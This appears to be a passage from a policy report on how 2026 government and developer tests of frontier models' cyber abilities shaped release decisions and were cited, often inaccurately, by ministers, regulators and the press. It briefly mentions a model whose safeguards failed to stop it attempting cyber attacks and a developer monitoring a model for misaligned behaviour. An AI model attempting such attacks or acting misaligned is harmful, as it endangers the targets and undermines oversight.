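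OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its own Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. The company still defended a gradual release, because "benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used". But it objected to letting the government decide who got access, which it said kept useful tools from defenders. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, also criticised the restrictions and warned that they could undermine the country's strategy in the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

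In July CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partners in their restricted programmes, under an initiative called Gold Eagle. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites both this report and the White House's statement that participation was voluntary. A capability test can help to show whether a model needs restricted access, but not which bank or power company should get it.

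### Astra and Mythos 5.1

GPT-6 Astra is the best example of test results changing a release, but the tests were OpenAI's own. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing after finding that the model might reach the Critical cyber threshold, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September it gave Astra to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying customers access within days. It kept the strongest cyber abilities limited to a small group of trusted testers.

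OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company strengthened protections against harmful cyber actions because Astra met the threshold. The company also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools. The overview does not attribute any of these decisions to a government test, and the company had already slowed the release based on its own evidence.

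Anthropic's next two models were Fable 5.1, which was available to the public, and Mythos 5.1, which went only to vetted users. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported on 10 September that the company had not let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, and that this had caused concern in the British government. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to add more partners, including foreign ones.

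Two weeks later, news broke that the White House had asked for American agencies to test new models first, a request that has since been reversed. Stan reports that an official told Politico this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". The dispute appears to be the most recent public case of the US government influencing access to a particular frontier model. It also shows that Anthropic did not treat a British test as a condition of release.

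### How often a result changed a release

The table covers the main release decisions of 2026 for which there is public evidence. A result counts as having changed a release only if the decision-makers gave it as a reason.

| Decision | Who made it | Evidence | Did a test result change the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview limited to partners, April | Anthropic | The company's assessment of the model's cyber abilities, with similar findings from AISI | Probably, but no specific score is known to have decided it |
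| GPT-5.5 released widely, spring | OpenAI | AISI results close to those of Mythos Preview | No sign of it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 blocked, 12 June | Commerce Department, with Trump's approval | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | No capability score was given as a reason |
| Both models restored, 26 June to 1 July | Commerce Department | CAISI's safeguard tests, Anthropic's new classifier and its commitments | Possibly |
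| GPT-5.6 limited to about 20 organisations, 26 June | OpenAI, at the administration's request | OpenAI's tests and a White House preview | Possibly |
| Astra slowed and partly restricted, August and September | OpenAI | The company's tests and expert assessments | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
| Mythos 5.1 limited to American organisations, September | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government | No specific test made public | No sign of it |

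By that standard, only one of the seven decisions, OpenAI's on Astra, demonstrably followed from test results. Those results came from OpenAI itself, which made a judgement from several kinds of evidence rather than applying a pass mark. None of the seven decisions has been shown to follow from government tests. In two cases, the restoration of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6, the government examined the safeguards or the model's abilities before it acted. What it found may have influenced those decisions, but officials may already have made up their minds for other reasons.

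This count probably understates the influence of government testing. CAISI keeps most of its evaluations private, so a company could have delayed a model after a warning without anyone outside knowing. A reassuring result can also influence a release without visibly changing it. If AISI had found a serious weakness in Fable 5's safeguards in May, Anthropic might have postponed the launch, so it may have gone ahead on 9 June partly because the testers found none.

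## How do benchmark results come to be cited in policy, business and the press?

Two days after AISI published its test of Mythos Preview, two British ministers cited the institute's work in an open letter to business leaders. The letter did not mention that the model had taken over a simulated company network, or that nobody had been defending the network. Short documents often left out the test's limitations, as the letter did, while longer ones usually included them. News sites repeated CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but members of Congress who wrote about Chinese AI mostly used other evidence.

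### Mythos Preview in the news

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, described AISI's results for Mythos before AISI did. City AM's *AI security officials test Anthropic cyber threat* reports that he called Mythos the "most capable model we've ever evaluated for cyber" and said it was the first to complete AISI's cyber range in full. He later explained that this range simulated a corporate network, which was a useful clarification because the model had failed AISI's industrial range. Within days, City AM's *Bank of England* reported that AISI had found Mythos the "most capable" model ever tested, omitting "for cyber".

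AISI published its own account on 13 April, which gave the success rate of 3 in 10 and clearly stated the limits. The Decoder included the main limit, that the networks were weakly defended, in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, put “unprecedented” in quotation marks, although AISI did not use the word in its post. Computing reported the scores correctly and noted that the conditions were controlled, but did not mention the lack of defenders.

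Articles more often left out the context of the 73% score on expert tasks. AISI wrote that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025, a year before it tested Mythos Preview. The full headline of BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks* adds "No AI Could Solve Before" without the date, though the article includes it. Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, wrote that no AI had done this "before now". Both wordings suggest a jump from nothing to 73%, but in AISI's later comparison, Mythos Preview scored only about 16 points higher than GPT-5.4, which was already on the market.

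Not every change made Mythos look more dangerous. Quinn's article was otherwise sceptical and stressed that the model had finished the network attack in only three attempts. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos Moment*, a law firm's advice to clients, listed the test's limits but concluded that AISI had "debunked extreme fears". AISI had not tried the model on a well-defended network, so it had no evidence either way about the most extreme fears. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, made the opposite mistake by writing that AISI had tested "real-world cyber capabilities".

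### Official warnings

Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, wrote in their letter of 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed". They told businesses that AISI assessed frontier models' capabilities to be doubling every four months, but did not describe the network takeover.

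AISI's estimate, made internally in February but not published until May, was 4.7 months. Rounding it to four months implies eightfold growth in a year instead of about sixfold. The ministers also applied the estimate to models' capabilities in general, although it covered only time horizons on cyber tasks. Kendall and Jarvis may have had a newer figure, since Mythos Preview had exceeded the earlier trend, but for about a month businesses had no published method to check it against.

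The four-month figure spread quickly. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* attributed it to AISI. An adviser at the security company Huntress told Computing that it was the detail that "should stop every leader in their tracks", though he specified that the figure concerned cyber offence.

Six days after the ministers' letter, the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services. In that letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, Black (2026) linked to AISI's post but called Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting vulnerabilities, whereas AISI had called it a "step up". Black probably did not mean to play the result down, because her next sentence calls it "a clear escalation". Still, a company that received both letters would have read the same test result described as a substantial improvement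 in the ministers' letter and an incremental one in Ofcom's.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was already giving advice on frontier AI before AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the NCSC and AISI published a joint blog post on 30 March, about a week before Anthropic announced Mythos. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* links the post to the institute's earlier research on simulated attacks. When AISI published the Mythos results, it directed readers to the joint post and to the NCSC's existing certification scheme, which brought new attention to guidance that the test had not prompted. *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, gives "significant commentary in recent weeks" about models such as Mythos as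 another reason for writing.

Financial regulators also responded before AISI published its results. When City AM reported plans for the Bank of England to chair a meeting on Mythos, Narayan's remarks were still the only public account of the test. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said that Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", referring to the company's announcement rather than AISI's results. A group of banks, authorities and the NCSC discussed the new models, and its members then said the sector was prepared (Insurance Journal, 2026). Officials could have seen AISI's findings privately by then, but their public statements followed Anthropic's claims.

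On 15 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury warned firms that the cyber capabilities of frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve". The text published by the FCA does not mention Mythos or AISI. In a copy posted by Neopay, a payments consultancy, as *FCA, Bank of England and Treasury joint statement on frontier AI models*, the words "cyber capabilities" link to an outside page, so the authorities may have cited a source through that link.

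The warning may be based on AISI's "practitioner" level, where Mythos Preview solved around 93% of tasks. But those tasks are isolated exercises, and the warning went further than AISI's published conclusion, which was about small and weakly defended networks.

By July the Bank of England was much more careful. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) credits AISI and reprints AISI's chart of progress, along with the token budget and the length of the longest task. The report also explains that the tests had no active defenders and did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, but it omits how often the models succeeded. Bailey (2026) wrote to the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee that week, citing AISI's test of GPT-5.5 and giving a similar caution, which his remark in April had lacked.

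UK Finance, the banks' trade body, then summarised the Bank's report for its members. The Bank had written that recent models had completed "both" of AISI's ranges. UK Finance (2026) wrote that the latest models were "both passing" range tests, using "both" for the models rather than the ranges. In AISI's May results, only Mythos Preview had completed both ranges, and GPT-5.5 had completed one. UK Finance kept the warning about well-defended targets, which matters more to a bank than how many ranges a model completed.

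Work that cites the original posts can still contain mistakes. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, gives Mythos Preview's expert score as 68.6% and cites AISI's April post. That post gives 73%, and the 68.6% comes from AISI's later comparison with GPT-5.5. The bulletin also states that GPT-5.5 "performed even better", although the gap was too small to rank the two models, and it does not mention that the simulated network had no defenders.

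The cost estimates from Aldasoro and colleagues should be treated with particular care. They calculated that a full attack would use about 100 million tokens and cost $5,000 to $10,000 with Mythos Preview, or as little as $50 to $100 with a cheap model such as DeepSeek. AISI had put the cost of the same number of tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.19. Repeated input probably explains most of the difference. At the prices listed by CAISI, 100 million input tokens cost $174 if they are all new and $1.45 if they are all stored on the developer's servers from earlier steps. More importantly, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not complete AISI's range, so nobody has shown that an attempt costing $50 to $100 would succeed.

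| Date in 2026 | Who wrote | Did they cite AISI's test? | Did they keep the main limit? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April | Kendall and Jarvis | Yes, by name | No | A doubling time of 4 months replaced the network takeover |
| 21 April | Black, for Ofcom | Yes, with a link | No | A "step up" became "incrementally more capable" |
| 15 May | FCA, Bank of England and Treasury | Not by name | No | Models were said to exceed a skilled practitioner |
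| July | Bank of England | Yes | Yes | The success rates disappeared |
| 9 July | Bailey | Yes, the test of GPT-5.5 | Yes | Little |
| July | Aldasoro and colleagues | Yes | No | A tiny difference became a ranking |
| 16 July | UK Finance | Yes, through the Bank's report | Yes | "Both" tests became "both" models |

### The eight-month estimate in Washington

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, found that the model was eight months behind the US frontier. It also found that the model was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American competitor, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported both findings. The Decoder's headline, "China is falling behind in the AI race", implied that the gap was growing, although the eight-month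 figure measures only its size.

In an August 2025 letter, Senator Young's office (2025) asked the commerce secretary how he would use CAISI to investigate the risks of Chinese open-source models, and requested a briefing for members of Congress. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models at the end of September, though the timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused it.

Legislators, however, made little use of the estimate when it arrived. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish again after the reported pause in its reports. The letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) cites the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation in a footnote as proof that CAISI publicly compares Chinese models with American ones, but it includes neither the eight-month estimate nor the finding on cost. Budd needed to show that the centre's work was valuable, and he could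 do that by pointing to the evaluation without giving its results.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, used a different figure in August. Khanna (2026) wrote that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind", citing a CNN article. He had good reason not to use CAISI's estimate of eight months, because the stronger Kimi K3 had come out since. But he was writing to the department that runs CAISI, and the press estimate gave officials no method to defend or correct. He did accurately quote CAISI and AISI's joint test of Kimi K3, in which the model's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyber attacks.

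The debate over chip exports has relied more on chip counts than on benchmark scores. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, argued for stricter controls in *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee. He based his account of America's lead on estimates that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Without citing any test result, he also called the model Mythos "a warning" of how powerful cyber capabilities could become, and he expected similar moments in biology.

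Supporters of export controls could cite the eight-month estimate as evidence that China is still behind, while opponents could answer that eight months is a small gap for a country with so few advanced chips of its own. Feith's explanations for the small gap include smuggled chips, which he estimates make up about a third of China's computing power, and Chinese developers' use of American models' answers to train their own. CAISI's estimate cannot settle the disagreement because it does not show what DeepSeek would have built with more or fewer chips.

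The cost finding may be more relevant to competition abroad. Feith worries that Chinese companies will export their AI, and many foreign customers would accept a model that is eight months behind if it were cheap enough. Neither Budd nor Khanna mentioned cost in his letter.

### How results reach officials and investors

Private briefings are the fastest channel and the hardest to check. Narayan and the two ministers all used AISI findings that the public could not yet read. According to Bailey, a group co-chaired by the Bank of England and UK Finance brought together firms, authorities, the NCSC and AISI in May to discuss frontier models. Developers also brief officials. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed, at Bailey's request, to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on weaknesses that Mythos had found.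 A company can tell regulators things that no public test covers, but it has an interest in how powerful its model appears.

Published evaluations are slower, but they let readers correct a bad summary. Anyone who doubted Ofcom's word "incrementally" could follow the link in the letter and read AISI's own words. System cards can also allow this if the developer prints the government's findings in full, as Anthropic did with AISI's results on Claude Opus 5. Readers can check much less when a developer quotes only a favourable sentence.

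The International AI Safety Report, an expert research review chaired by Yoshua Bengio for a large group of governments, takes even longer to produce. Its second edition came out in February 2026, before AISI and CAISI had produced either result. Such a review can compare many studies and explain their limits, but models change every few weeks, so readers need newer evidence about the latest ones.

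Testimony and company filings reach people who may never read an evaluation. Feith discussed Mythos in testimony to senators who were considering export bills. Anthropic told investors in its November securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI research, but it based that judgement on expectations, so investors could not trace it to a benchmark score.

### Who gains from a striking result

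Developers benefit when a model looks powerful and when they can show that a government has tested it. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview called it "our most capable frontier model to date" and described "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. In June, Anthropic pointed to government testing when it defended Fable 5's safeguards. AISI's result helped with both aims because it supported the claim of unusual ability and showed that the company had let outsiders check it.

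This is why critics suspected that Anthropic's claims were marketing. The Decoder relayed claims that Anthropic had restricted Mythos for publicity, or because it lacked the computing power to serve more customers, but called them speculation. Quinn cited an analysis by Tom's Hardware, which found that Anthropic had extrapolated its claim of thousands of serious flaws from fewer than 200 manually checked reports. AISI's test addresses only part of this criticism, because it confirmed that the model could attack a simulated network but did not count flaws in real software.

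Epoch AI reports that other sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that its launch did not cause a catastrophe. The benchmark results are a fair reason to doubt that Mythos was unique. The lack of a catastrophe is weaker evidence, because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and attackers may need time to learn how to use a new model.

Investors can react strongly to a developer's own claims before any government evaluator has published a result. Aldasoro and colleagues found that the shares of several cybersecurity companies fell sharply, relative to the market, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

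Testing agencies need to show that they are useful, and a striking result helps them do so. In their letter, Kendall and Jarvis called AISI "the most advanced capability of any government in the world" for understanding frontier AI. Budd used CAISI's evaluations to defend the centre when its ability to publish was in doubt. But an agency loses credibility if it exaggerates, and AISI's prominent list of limits suggests that it worried about this at least as much as about showing its usefulness.

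Security companies sell protection, so they gain from alarm. Reporters have less money at stake, but a headline has room for one number, and "73%" is easier to understand than a success rate that depends on the token budget.

### The case for simple figures

One argument for simplifying technical findings is that people outside the field won't use them otherwise. A board that has ten minutes for cyber risk will not study statistical models of task difficulty. But it can estimate roughly how long it has to prepare if it hears that attackers may be able to download today's best capabilities in four to eight months, the Bank of England's range for the lag of open-weight models.

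The British warnings partly support this argument. Kendall and Jarvis recommended board discussions, basic protections and the NCSC's free warning service, and wrote that businesses needed the same measures against traditional attacks. This advice would have been just as good if the doubling time had been 4.7 months, or if Mythos Preview had succeeded once instead of three times.

The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long exercise in which nine public organisations used frontier models to search their published code for weaknesses. They spent £13,000 on tokens, identified 407 weaknesses, some of which they already knew about, and fixed all the critical ones. The organisers warned that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities". They found that the design of the search and the work of human experts mattered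 more than which leading model a team used.

Simple figures do more harm when a decision depends on the details they leave out. A bank with a good security team needs to know that AISI's network had no defenders, and an insurer setting prices needs to know that the attack failed seven times in ten. Both facts can be stated briefly. In The Record's *UK warns businesses to address cyber risks amid Anthropic AI panic*, Oxford professor Ciaran Martin compared Mythos to a striker who scores brilliantly against teams with no goalkeeper. His comparison is as easy to remember as a percentage, and it includes the most important limitation, the lack of defenders.

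Nobody seems to have systematically studied how policy documents cite AI benchmarks, so it is unknown how often officials leave out a result's limitations or change a number. The 2025 review of 445 benchmarks examined how researchers design and justify their tests, not what officials later write about them. Mythos Preview and DeepSeek V4 Pro attracted unusual attention, which may have led to more careless summaries but also to more people ready to correct them.
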